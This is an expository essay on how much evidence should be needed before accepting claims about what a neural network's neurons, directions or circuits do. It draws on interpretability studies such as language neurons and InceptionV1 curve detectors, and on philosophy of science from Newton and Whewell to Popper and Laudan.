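# When to accept an untested hypothesis about what part of a neural network does

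## What is claimed about a network's parts, and why there is no answer key

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. An automated training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what trained networks do by finding out what their parts do.

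The field has an advantage over most sciences of complicated things, because anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and run the network again. But these are only numbers, and the file contains no notes explaining that one neuron detects curves and another tracks the language of a text. Programmers decide how many layers there are and how the layers connect, and training determines the rest. Kästner and Crook observe in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that after training the parts take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. They therefore recommend studying complex networks much as biologists study organisms.

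A functional claim is a statement of what a part of a network does, as opposed to what its weights and activations are. For most parts of most networks, there is no ground truth (an independently established answer) to check such a claim against.

### The parts and the tools

A component is any part of a network that someone claims has a function. The simplest is the neuron, which produces one number for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that a language model reads. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, that is active almost only on French text. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, are also components. A direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighting of many neurons, is a component too.

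A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as such a direction. For example, a feature might be that a text is in French or that a name belongs to an athlete. Confusingly, researchers also use the word for the neuron or direction itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind and call the internal item the "vehicle" and the property it represents the "content".

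A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt.

Some of the tools are for reading a network, and others are for intervening in it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. To find their language neurons, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes, each limited to a single neuron, to classify passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament by language.

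Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. Holding one such neuron at zero raised the smallest Pythia model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) by an average of 8 per cent on French passages, but hardly changed it on passages in other languages.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. A researcher might record a unit's value on a French sentence, write that value into a run on an English sentence, and check whether the prediction shifts towards French words. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies this method to BERT, an older text network, to search for neurons that help distinguish machine-written from human-written text.

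A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as sums of a few learned directions. It approximates an activation vector h by Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all entries of z are zero. Each column is a candidate feature, which researchers name afterwards from the texts on which it is most active. *LangFIR* (2026) identifies such directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For most languages tested, zeroing the top two directions for a language raised the loss substantially on that language and negligibly on the others.

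### Five claims in one label

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a language model and labels it "French text". The label can stand for at least five claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. The unit is active on French text.
2. A probe can decode French from the unit: its activity separates French from other text.
3. The network uses the unit when it processes French.
4. The unit plays a specified role, such as raising the probability of common French words.
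5. The unit belongs to a specified mechanism, in which other components depend on it in a stated way.

The second claim is that a unit's activity distinguishes French from other text. A unit that is active on French may be just as active on Spanish, in which case you can't tell the two apart from its activity. The second claim can also hold without the first, as with a unit that is inactive on French and active on everything else. Probers usually report an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged passages that are French and recall R is the share of French passages that the probe flags. The score depends heavily on which other texts the researcher includes. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found while probing for hockey players appears, on a wider range of text, to be a neuron for Canada. Another picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95,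 although titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which are too rare in a random sample to show up in the summary statistics.

The third claim is about what the network relies on, rather than what an observer can read from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction the second of their principles for inferring mechanisms, most of which come from the history of neuroscience. They point out that experimenters can decode an object's category from many areas of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise the object.

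A probe can identify a neuron that distinguishes German from English even when the network barely depends on that neuron. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched the saved training stages of the smallest Pythia model and found 229 neurons that at some stage separated the two languages with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the prediction of either language, but the count somewhat overstates the evidence, since most of the 229 lost their selectivity soon after acquiring it. The neuron that mattered most is a clearer example. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved stage, but ablating it at the 20th raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent, and the increase passed 10 per cent only late in training.

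An ablation with no effect may mean that the network does not use the information, or that it keeps the information in many places. English was the exception to *LangFIR*'s result, since zeroing the English directions changed almost nothing in most layers. *LangFIR* suggests that English is spread over so many directions that removing two of them makes little difference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks neurons by their estimated causal importance for a language and ablates the top fraction. Ablating the Chinese set selectively damaged Chinese in all 17 models tested, but the selective effect for English was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them, although these models plainly process English. A network may also use a part only slightly. In the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, with 6.9 billion weights, ablating a language neuron did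 0.2 per cent damage instead of 8.

The fourth claim is about what the unit is for. A French unit could raise the probability of common French words, or it could switch on later neurons that complete French phrases, and ablating it would harm the prediction of French either way. Hu and colleagues' third principle distinguishes causal relevance from causal role for this reason. They warn that briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, because the sudden silence disturbs other circuits downstream, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. A related complication in language models is that later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and deriving from it which quantities should change under intervention and which should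 not.

Quirke and colleagues measured the German neuron's direct and indirect contributions to the output separately. They first ran the model normally and stored the activity of every later layer. Then they ran it again with the neuron ablated and patched the stored activity back in, so that only the neuron's direct contribution was missing. The reverse procedure isolated the indirect contribution, which passes through later layers. Both contributions were large. The neuron directly raises the probability of frequent German tokens and also affects what later neurons do, so a one-line label for its role would have left out one of these effects.

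The fifth claim requires specifying how the roles relate to one another, which is Hu and colleagues' fourth principle. In the German case, the proposed mechanism has two stages. Neurons in late layers recognise and continue short token sequences common in German, but only when the German neuron in an earlier layer is active. Ablating that neuron in the fully trained model more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token German sequences. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so the result supports the existence of such a mechanism but doesn't show how much of the model's processing of German depends on it.

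Two more of the principles concern what counts as a "unit". The first principle is that the choice of object (a neuron, a direction, a circuit) is a hypothesis, and finding something at one level does not show that the network organises the computation at that level. The fifth is that researchers should look for what stays constant across training runs, tasks and models, and reconsider their choice of object if what stays constant is something else. Hu and colleagues therefore do not want researchers to use the principles as a checklist to complete in order.

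The remaining principle, numbered zero because it underlies the others, is that every inference of this kind depends on how the researcher made the measurement. The two language-neuron studies ablated neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron to zero, which tests what happens when it is inactive. Quirke and colleagues set it to its average value on English text, which tests what happens when it behaves as it does on English. The results need not agree, and such differences can reverse a conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reruns a circuit analysis of a single behaviour in one model under many defensible combinations of analytic choices. About 48 per cent of the combinations placed the behaviour in early layers and about 44 per cent in late layers.

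It is easy to slide from one claim to another in a written report, since "encodes French" could mean any of the five. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a different ladder, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that sorts questions by the evidence they need. Its rungs are association (does the activity go with French?), intervention (does changing the activity change the output?) and counterfactual (for this particular sentence, would a different activity have changed the output?). In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claims on a higher rung than their evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad research. The count depends on their own decisions about what verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" imply, but it is still a good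 reason to ask which of the five claims the author of any label means.

### Three ways for the answer to be missing

People who say that interpretability lacks ground truth can mean quite different things by it, and the French unit can illustrate all of them.

The answer may exist but be unknown because finding it takes too much work. Whether the unit also fires on some rare kind of non-French text has a definite answer, which enough computing would find. Gurnee and colleagues found that their French neuron was active on French names in passages that were not in French. They add that a random sample of text would probably miss any sufficiently rare trigger, so proving that the neuron responds only to French would require searching billions of tokens.

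A claim is harder to judge when no independent instrument could check it. Suppose that the unit represents "the next word should be French" and not "this text is French". The two almost always go together in ordinary writing, so collecting more of it will not separate them. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether a network treats two properties separately without cases in which one varies and the other does not. Such cases are easy to construct for French, and an English request for a translation into French is one. It is much less clear what they would look like for "honesty", or who could label them. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to "cryptography without a Rosetta Stone", since interpreters have no list of the concepts a network uses. The usual substitute is explanations by human experts. But experts generally reach theirs with the same probes and ablations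 that are in question, so their agreement is a weak check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that apparent agreement between an automated system and human-written explanations hid deeper problems of evaluation.

Finally, there may be no single right answer. Sparse autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations more or less finely, so one might return a direction for French and another separate directions for French verse and French legal prose. Williams and colleagues question whether one of these divisions must be the true one, as researchers often assume when they treat the variation as a defect. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain or control, without supposing that one description is the real one. The human concepts used as labels are no more clearly defined, as Gurnee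 and colleagues concede when they ask what French is. Whether evidence could ever single out one explanation is a separate dispute. Even if there are several valid ways to divide up a network, some claims are plainly false. For example, a unit that fires equally on all languages is not a French unit under any of them.

More searching helps in the first of these situations but not in the third, where a claim has to name the purpose and the level of description before anyone can assess it. Often nobody knows which of the three applies. Researchers still make functional claims, and others build on them, sometimes when deciding whether a system is safe to use. A researcher can work on an unconfirmed claim without committing to much, but accepting it means relying on it as a premise in further reasoning or action. The question is what evidence should be enough to accept a claim at each of the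 five levels when there is no answer to check it against.

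## Careful observation or bold conjecture: the dispute in the philosophy of science

Long before neural networks existed, scientists had to decide whether to believe claims they couldn't independently check. Nobody could see what holds the planets in their orbits or what light is made of. Philosophers of science drew many of their standards for accepting hypotheses from these cases, and for three centuries they have disagreed about how far scientists may go beyond what they observe.

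### Newton's refusal

Isaac Newton's *Principia* stated a law of gravity without explaining what causes gravity. In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not been able to discover the cause from the phenomena, "and I frame no hypotheses". This quotation is from a 1729 translation. A modern translation uses "feign" instead of "frame" for Newton's Latin verb *fingo*, which can mean either.

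The remark applies only to hypotheses in Newton's sense, meaning anything not deduced from the phenomena. He did not count his own law as one, because he thought he had inferred particular propositions from observation and then generalised them by induction. He was therefore willing to assert that gravity depends on the quantity of matter in a body and weakens with the square of the distance, at least as far out as Saturn. He refused to assert a cause merely because it would explain the law.

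Newton's main target was Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the sun. He pointed out that two of Kepler's laws would require the fluid to turn in incompatible ways. The first law says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For the fluid to obey it, the time T that a layer takes to go round would have to grow as the square of its distance r from the sun (T ∝ r²). But the second, which relates the periods of different planets to their distances, requires T ∝ r^(3/2). Comets were a further problem, since they travel through all parts of the heavens more freely than such a fluid would allow.

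Newton was willing to publish a hypothesis that he would not assert or build on. The essay ends with a "most subtle Spirit" hidden in all bodies, which he thought might cause cohesion, electricity, light and sensation. He then breaks off because there are too few experiments to establish the laws by which it operates.

### Was the ellipse in the data?

William Whewell, who wrote a long history of the sciences before he wrote about their philosophy, thought that discoverers relied on conjecture much more than Newton's slogan suggests. He and John Stuart Mill argued about this, using Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse as their test case.

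Kepler worked from positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded. Whewell held that the idea of an ellipse came from Kepler's own mind and that Kepler used it to connect the positions. Whewell called this colligation. Coko, in *Hypothesis and Consilience*, reports that Whewell compared it to reading a coded message, where the reader can see the letters and their order but has to supply the key.

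Mill examined this theory in *System of Logic*, in a chapter called "Of Inductions improperly so called". He argued that Kepler had added nothing to the facts, because Mars really does move in an ellipse and someone with good enough eyes in the right place could have watched it do so. Kepler had therefore only described the observations. Mill did allow that Kepler made an induction when he concluded that Mars would stay on the ellipse and had followed it between observations.

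Whewell replied that if the ellipse were merely the sum of the observations, anyone who had them would have found it, including Kepler while he was still trying other curves. He agreed that the ellipse was in the facts, but thought this didn't help anyone who couldn't see it there. Kepler's law is also in Kepler's book, he said, but a reader who knows no Latin won't find it. Whewell's history of science supports his argument, since it records that Kepler at first adopted the ellipse only to simplify his calculations, and so used the idea before he believed it.

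Whewell seems to be right about how discovery works. Someone who reads the passages that most activate a unit in a language model must already have the idea of "French" or "Canada" to see what the passages share. But Mill is still right on his main point, that an idea is correct only if something in the facts corresponds to it, wherever the idea came from.

Mill also thought that different descriptions of the same facts could all be true, but different explanations could not. Circles upon circles (the epicycles of ancient astronomy) and ellipses both describe planetary motion to some degree of accuracy, but he saw a whirling fluid and a central force as rival explanations of it. Whewell disagreed even about these, saying that supporters of the fluid had revised it until it produced the same inverse-square force, so the two theories no longer conflicted. The same question comes up for claims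 about what a unit in a neural network does. "Active on French text" is a description that can be true alongside many others, while "raises the probability of French words" is a claim about the unit's effect on the output, so it can conflict with a rival account.

Whewell defended conjecture in *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858), writing that advances usually require "some boldness and license in guessing", but also that a discoverer must be ready to drop a guess as soon as the facts go against it. His model was Newton. When Newton first supposed that gravity holds the moon in its orbit, his hypothesis implied that the moon should fall sixteen feet in the time that, by his calculations, it fell only thirteen. Whewell observes that a man in love with his theory would have invented a reason for the difference, but Newton put the idea aside.

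According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell generally used the word "guess" for a conclusion that someone had reached by weak inference and not yet confirmed. He called Copernicus's sun-centred system an induction, but dismissed the one that Aristarchus had proposed in the third century BCE as a hasty hypothesis. Whewell therefore cared about how a scientist had arrived at a hypothesis as well as how it fared afterwards.

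### Does a successful prediction count for more?

Whewell set three tests for a hypothesis: prediction, consilience and coherence. The first requires it to correctly predict new facts of the kind it was made to explain. He admitted that false theories can do this. Astronomers using epicycles predicted eclipses, and chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston correctly predicted the results of many chemical combinations.

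He gave much more weight to consilience, in which a hypothesis made to explain one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton's inverse-square law accounted for the relation between the planets' distances and their periods, and it also explained the shape of their orbits and their changing speed. The force that Newton inferred from irregularities in the motions of the moon and planets also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the earth's axis. In optics, Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly matched his earlier figure from the colours of thin films.

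Coherence means that a theory needs no new parts as scientists extend it to new facts. The phlogiston theory failed this test because some substances gain weight when they burn, so its defenders had to suppose that phlogiston has negative weight.

Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had favoured a hypothesis that later proved false, but it would be hard to say this today. His best examples were Newtonian gravitation and the wave theory of light. Physicists have since replaced Newtonian gravitation with general relativity and abandoned the elastic medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also lists theories that made successful new predictions despite being badly wrong, including Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Some philosophers answer that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes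 tend to survive in its successors. Even if they are right, scientists who hold the theory may be unable to tell which parts those are.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters that a fact was still unknown when someone proposed the hypothesis. Whewell thought it mattered a great deal, because a successful prediction is what we should expect if the theory is true and would be very hard to explain otherwise. Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should care about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, combined with the data, makes the hypothesis stronger. If the hypothesis was only a guess, in his view, proposing it first adds nothing. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation,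 and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) counts Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper on Whewell's side.

In Maher's own argument, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the hundredth, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now hold the same hypothesis on the same data, but almost everyone would rather bet with the second person. Maher argues that the 99 successes show that this person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if the prior probability of having such a method were one in a billion billion, after the 99 successes a reliable method would be hundreds of billions of times more likely than luck.

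The philosopher Marc Lange changed only the sequence, so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem about equally likely to be right about the next toss, even though only one of them predicted the pattern. Lange concludes that the predictor's success mattered in the original case only as evidence that an apparently random sequence followed a pattern. In the alternating sequence, anyone can see the pattern without that evidence.

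Data can also support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, finds that 30 per cent are black and concludes that about 30 per cent of those in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well because we already know what sort of process produced the draws and only one number was in doubt. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober say the danger is overfitting, where a theorist with enough adjustable parameters matches the noise in the data as well as the pattern. To guard against this, they use a standard score, log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k, where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If we can calculate the score for two rival theories, it makes no further difference which theorist saw the data before building the theory. If we can't, a record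 of successful prediction is useful evidence that a theory is not overfitted.

Douglas and Magnus's *State of the Field* (2013) describes the underlying disagreement as whether support depends only on the logical relation between theory and evidence, or also on how people developed and tested the theory. The examples above suggest that this history matters mainly when it would tell us something we can't check directly. That is usually the case with labels for parts of networks. A researcher who names a direction after reading its twenty most activating passages has fitted the name to those passages, and nobody has a formula for how much freedom the researcher had in choosing it. A name chosen this way can be wrong, as the "hockey" neuron that turned out to respond to Canada shows. Checking the label against new text would be a test of Whewell's first kind. If the label also correctly predicted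 the effect of ablating the unit, that would be closer to consilience.

### Popper's reversal

In the twentieth century Karl Popper kept the emphasis on prediction but dropped the requirement that a hypothesis come from the facts. He argued that no number of observations can establish a general theory or even make it probable. On this view, Newton's law was as much a hypothesis as Descartes's fluid. He therefore held that a scientist needs no evidence before proposing a theory and may get the idea from anywhere.

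Popper judged a theory by how much it rules out. He was struck that followers of Marx and Freud could explain whatever happened by adjusting their explanations afterwards. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers could have found that it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper would count a result in a theory's favour only if, without the theory, we would have expected a result incompatible with the theory. He also objected to rescuing a theory with an extra assumption that nobody can test independently.

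Popper's view implies that a scientist should often prefer the less probable of two claims. Suppose one claim is "this unit is active on French text" and another is "this unit is active on French text and on nothing else". The second entails the first, so it cannot be more probable. But it rules out much more, since one Spanish sentence that activates the unit would refute it but not the first. Someone who wanted only to avoid error would stop at the first claim and learn little. For Popper, the second is the better conjecture, and surviving a wide search for counterexamples counts for more because it could have failed in more ways. Imre Lakatos later extended this approach to whole research programmes, and Deborah Mayo developed a statistical account of what makes a test severe.

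The main objection to Popper concerns theories that have survived testing. He said that scientists should tentatively accept such a theory, but he also denied that past success is any evidence of truth. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that he could not consistently hold both views. Suppose an engineer must choose between two formulas for the load that a bridge will bear, one of which has passed many demanding tests while the other has passed none. The tests favor the first formula only if they give some reason to expect it to hold for the next bridge, which would be the inductive support that Popper rejected. Otherwise, the engineer might as well use the other formula. Popper answered that, since we have to choose, it is rational to choose the best-tested theory. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to see why unless surviving tests is a sign that a theory will go on working.

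Most of Popper's account of testing is compatible with the objection. One can agree with him that risky tests are the informative ones and also hold that passing them is evidence for a hypothesis, which he would reject.

### Pursuit and acceptance

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already separated two things that Popper's "tentative acceptance" runs together. Peirce used the word abduction for the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. He thought that this step justifies only a suspicion that the hypothesis is true, which is a reason to test it. (Many later philosophers have treated a similar form of reasoning, inference to the best explanation, as a reason for belief.)

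Anyone can think of more hypotheses than they have time to test, so Peirce treated the choice among them as a problem of economy. A hypothesis that is quick to test may deserve to go first even if it is probably false, because the test will soon rule it out if it is. An improbable hypothesis may also deserve a long test if its truth would have important consequences. Suppose one hypothesis has a 60 per cent chance of being right and takes twenty working days to test, while each of forty others has a 5 per cent chance and takes half a day. Testing the forty also takes twenty days and should on average turn up two that are true. If all the hypotheses would be equally valuable if true, testing the forty is the better use of the time.

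Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis includes a history of these ideas, says the modern distinction between acceptance and pursuit emerged after Lakatos. Larry Laudan gave it its best-known form in 1977. In his version, a scientist can have good reasons to pursue a theory, or work on it, without having good reasons to accept it. Earlier philosophers' accounts left little room for reasons for pursuit. As Laudan describes their approach, they excluded from the philosophical reconstruction of a case any activities that did not help determine whether a hypothesis was true, even if those activities were rational.

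*Rationally Warranted Promise*, a recent paper on what makes an idea worth pursuing, tries to refine Laudan's distinction. Philosophers have not agreed on the criteria for pursuing an idea. Laudan's criterion was how fast the idea solves problems, so a young theory could deserve work even if an older rival had solved more. *Rationally Warranted Promise* lists empirical fertility and potential coherence among the later proposals. Meeting these criteria is a reason to spend time on an idea, but the idea can still be false.

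Part of the dispute disappears once we separate pursuing a hypothesis from accepting it. If "frame no hypotheses" were a rule about what to investigate, it would have kept Kepler from trying out his ellipse. It is more reasonable as a rule about what to build on, though too strict if it requires deducing laws from the data. Newton's handling of his "subtle Spirit" fits this second reading. Whewell made a similar division when he wrote that freedom to guess makes discovery possible and that we judge the guesses by observation. Popper's advice to be bold is about which claims to test. It doesn't cover when to start relying on the claims that survive, which was Salmon's complaint.

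This division does not settle the dispute between Whewell and Mill, which was about acceptance. They disagreed about whether a hypothesis deserves more trust for predicting a fact than for fitting one already known, and whether success across unlike kinds of fact can make it certain. How promising a hypothesis is, and how little effort it takes to test, have no bearing on either question. A researcher with a thousand units to screen can reasonably take a few minutes to test a "deception" label that has one chance in fifty of being right. But an engineer who relies on the same label to conclude that a model is not deceiving its users has accepted it, and needs evidence that it is true.

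## Speculate first: interpretability as an early natural science

The best-known argument for boldness in interpretability comes from a group then at OpenAI, whose lead author was the researcher Chris Olah. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying networks one neuron and one weight at a time, much as biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they described as "deliberately speculative":

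1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even in networks trained for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that new cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The group concludes that stating a strong version of an idea is worthwhile even if it may turn out to be false.

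Speculating first is good advice about what to pursue. Schwann stated his claims separately, so later biologists could drop one and keep the others. But his example gives much less reason to accept a bold claim, because we remember him for the two claims that were right, and people whose bold claims all failed rarely appear in textbooks.

Olah and colleagues don't need all three of their claims to be true. If the third, universality, were false and different networks did not learn similar features, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks, like anatomists in a world where every species had an unrelated anatomy. Their evidence for universality, which they called "anecdotal", was that they had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image classifiers with different designs. They also noted that the similarities others had reported might not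 be evidence of shared features, since a detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dogs' bodies in another would be highly correlated without being the same feature. The evidence has grown since then. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites many findings that separately trained networks represent data in similar ways, sometimes down to individual neurons, but adds that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

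### Do curve detectors detect curves?

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose curves because they fall between edges, which most researchers agree networks detect, and things like faces and ears, which many doubted networks detect. They gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then examined the neurons' behaviour in detail, with much of the work on a single neuron, 3b:379.

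They began with feature visualisation, adjusting an image until it made a neuron fire as strongly as possible. This always produced a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing different kinds of image, which counts against the idea that the neuron responds to some object that often has curves. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 are of clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector. Everything in an optimised image, however, is there because it made the neuron fire more.

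An optimised image might be nothing like what the neuron normally receives, so the second argument uses ordinary photographs. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from clear curves and weaker ones from imperfect curves, while curves facing the other way suppressed the neuron. But strong activations are very rare. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's total activity.

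They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. To check, they traced the neuron's activity back to the layer before it and drew what had excited it. Many of the photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves turned out to contain faint ones, and the group suggests that in these cases the neuron is better at detecting curves than a person. This may be right, but the check isn't fully independent. They made the drawings from the responses of earlier neurons, and the earlier neurons that matter most to 3b:379 are simple curve and line detectors, so the drawings are likely to contain curves.

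Photographs also vary in colour, texture and subject all at once, so for the third argument the group drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. Colour and brightness made little difference, and some simple drawings excited the neuron by 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. A more serious alternative explanation was that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation, since it responds weakly even to straight edges. To test this, the group drew sharp angles and rounded them in stages, and the neuron's strongest response grew with each stage. Barely visible changes to a curve could also alter the response by several standard deviations, so the neuron is a fragile detector.

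The fourth argument addresses the possibility that the ten neurons are unrelated and each responds to its own curved objects. As you slowly rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, its activity fades and the next neuron in the family starts to fire. Together the neurons cover nearly every orientation, with some gaps. If the layer represents curves at every orientation, something else should cover the missing ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill gaps of this kind, which modestly supports the original description.

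Test images cannot rule out that a neuron also fires for a stimulus nobody thought to try. The weights are more informative because they include every connection through which the previous layer can affect the neuron. In the fifth argument, Olah and colleagues examined the weights from early curve detectors to later ones. An early detector with a similar orientation excites the later neuron at every point along the curve, and one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of firing, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

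The sixth argument is that later neurons use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This makes it unlikely that the response to curves is a by-product that the network ignores. But the names of those later neurons depend on the same kinds of evidence and can be debatable. A neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until the group noticed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. They call this a judgement call and a good example of how subjective interpretability can be.

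Finally, an algorithm read off the weights might sound plausible and still fail to detect curves. Olah and colleagues addressed this problem by setting all the weights of a new circuit by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial neurons respond to curves of many sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as the natural ones. The proposed algorithm is therefore enough to produce roughly this behaviour, though a different algorithm might also produce it.

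The case is strong because a rival hypothesis has to explain the evidence behind all seven arguments. The clock hypothesis, for example, cannot explain the artificial drawings or the weights. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to a different orientation, and that anything else that makes them fire must be rare or have a weak effect. They do not claim to have excluded a rare second function, and they can't explain why the neurons respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, which they call combing. The evidence is least direct on how much the network relies on the neurons, since none of the seven arguments, as *Zoom In* lists them, covers what happens to the network's classifications when someone disables the neurons.

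*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, has since revised the account of what the basic unit is. It analysed InceptionV1 with a method that groups directions into blocks instead of treating each one as a separate feature, and found that the curve detectors all read from a single manifold, a continuous shape that occupies a few dimensions of activation space. The neurons still respond to curves, so the earlier finding stands. But if many other concepts also turn out to be manifolds, the part of the first claim that equates features with directions may be wrong, as was Schwann's claim that cells form like crystals.

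### Predicting the effect of an edit

Olah and colleagues did not want speculation to be immune from testing. They describe claims about circuits as "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. In a simple case, a neuron's activity is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the activities of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Adding δ to the weight w₁ adds δx₁ to the sum. For a small enough circuit, therefore, predicting its behaviour is a matter of calculation.

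But the calculation alone does not test the label, because it gives the same answer whether we call the neuron a curve detector or a clock detector. A prediction tests the label only if it depends on the label. For example, if the weights implement curve detection, rotating the whole pattern of weights by 90 degrees should produce a neuron that responds to curves turned by 90 degrees. The hand-built circuit also tests the label, because its designers had to work from their idea of how to detect a curve.

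This kind of testing takes a lot of work and covers very little of the network. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but hope that with enough effort researchers can break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months, though they say the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance, as they were for curves. But a label assigned at a glance has not been tested against the seven arguments, and a glance at the photographs with the strongest activations would have suggested clocks.

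### When nobody knows the alternatives

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) argues that testing two hypotheses with a measurement on which they differ works well only when the right hypothesis is probably among the candidates. This answers the objection that researchers should run such tests instead of exploring. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a particular rival because they know the serious candidates. A physicist in the 1800s who compared the explanations then available for the sun's heat would have missed nuclear physics and favoured one wrong answer over another.

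An observation with a probability of 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under another favours the first by 20 to 1. But if there is a third hypothesis that nobody has thought of, under which the probability is 0.9, the observation favours that one over the first by 4.5 to 1. Comparing the original two more carefully would not reveal this.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond when there is fine detail on one side of their visual field and only coarse detail on the other, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. These neurons at first confused Olah and colleagues, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as a feature its authors would not have expected. Someone who tested only whether they were edge detectors or texture detectors would probably have accepted one of those labels.

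*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes an imaginary component that becomes more active when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. A researcher might conclude that the component is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Anyone who knew some thermodynamics would suspect that it was tracking entropy.

This is a strong argument for exploring before testing, but a hypothesis still needs testing once someone has thought of it. Checking rival explanations is worthwhile even when the list is incomplete. Cammarata and colleagues could not have listed everything that might excite 3b:379, but they did check clocks and angles, which makes the label more credible.

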